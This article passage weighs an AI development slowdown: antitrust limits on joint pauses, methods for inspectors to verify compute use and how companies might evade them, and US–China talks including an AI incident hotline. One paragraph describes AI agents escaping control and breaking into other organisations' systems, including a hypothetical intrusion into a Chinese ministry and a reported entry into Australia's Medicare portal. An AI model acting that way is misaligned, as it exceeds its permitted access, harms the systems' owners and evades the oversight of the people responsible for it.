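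The figures roughly support him if the delay is short. He puts the lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, and Epoch AI's average is seven months. A waiting period that caused a two-month delay would not use up that lead.

Lifland thinks this would not allow enough time, because making the risk very small will take many years and researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing. So the two men disagree about China mostly because they disagree about how long safety research will take.

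### Does competition law forbid a slowdown?

Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products could easily be one, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves because, they said, low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court held that they could not justify the ban by arguing that competition was itself dangerous. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown on safety grounds would be making much the same argument.

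Competition law leaves companies other ways to slow down. A company may slow down on its own, even in response to a rival's slowdown, as long as the two have no agreement. Publicly offering to pause if others do is riskier, since the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over invitations to collude. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, and if Congress sets a limit, obeying it is not a conspiracy. The Defense Production Act allows the government to approve some voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 for makers and distributors of medical supplies, but whether it could cover a slowdown in AI is untested.

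### Can anyone check?

What an inspector would have to see depends on the rule.

| Rule | What an inspector needs to see | How a company might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A delay before a large training run | Which chips are working together, and since when | Call the run an experiment, or split it between sites |
| A wait before a new model does research | Which models staff and AI agents are using | Describe a big advance as a minor update |
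| A cap on research compute | All the company's chips, owned or rented, and what they are doing | Hide chips, or label capabilities research as safety work |

Some ways of checking on AI companies already work. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, though not whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. Outsiders with access to a company's internal evidence can find out more, as METR did at Anthropic. Outside assessors at OpenAI work in a secure environment on its premises, with a procedure for disputes. These evaluators all depend on the company's cooperation, so for now they can check a willing company much better than a dishonest one.

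Checking a distrustful rival is harder. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method that would work like this:

1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on.
2. The developer gives inspectors a record of the training that it says produced those weights.
3. The inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the results with the snapshots.
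4. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

Inspectors would need to check only a small number of snapshots. If 5 per cent came from forbidden training, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), however many chips the company had. But the checks would not reveal a data centre that the inspectors did not know about. Researchers have tried parts of such schemes on small models, but no developer has publicly shown one working in a frontier data centre. Chip tracking is closer to practical use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in.

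### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, around a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this in a footnote.

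A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, as OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' systems, China might take it for a deliberate attack unless the United States explained quickly. But a hotline carries only what each side chooses to report, and even Australia, an American ally, waited about three months to hear that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal. A hotline also leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like.

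An agreement between the United States and China to limit the speed of AI development would need inspections, and China would want something in return. The obvious offer is access to chips, since the two governments have already traded concessions over chips and minerals. But Amodei wants to keep the export controls because they protect the lead that would let American companies slow down. Trading the controls away would make sense only if the inspections were good enough for American companies to slow down without that lead.
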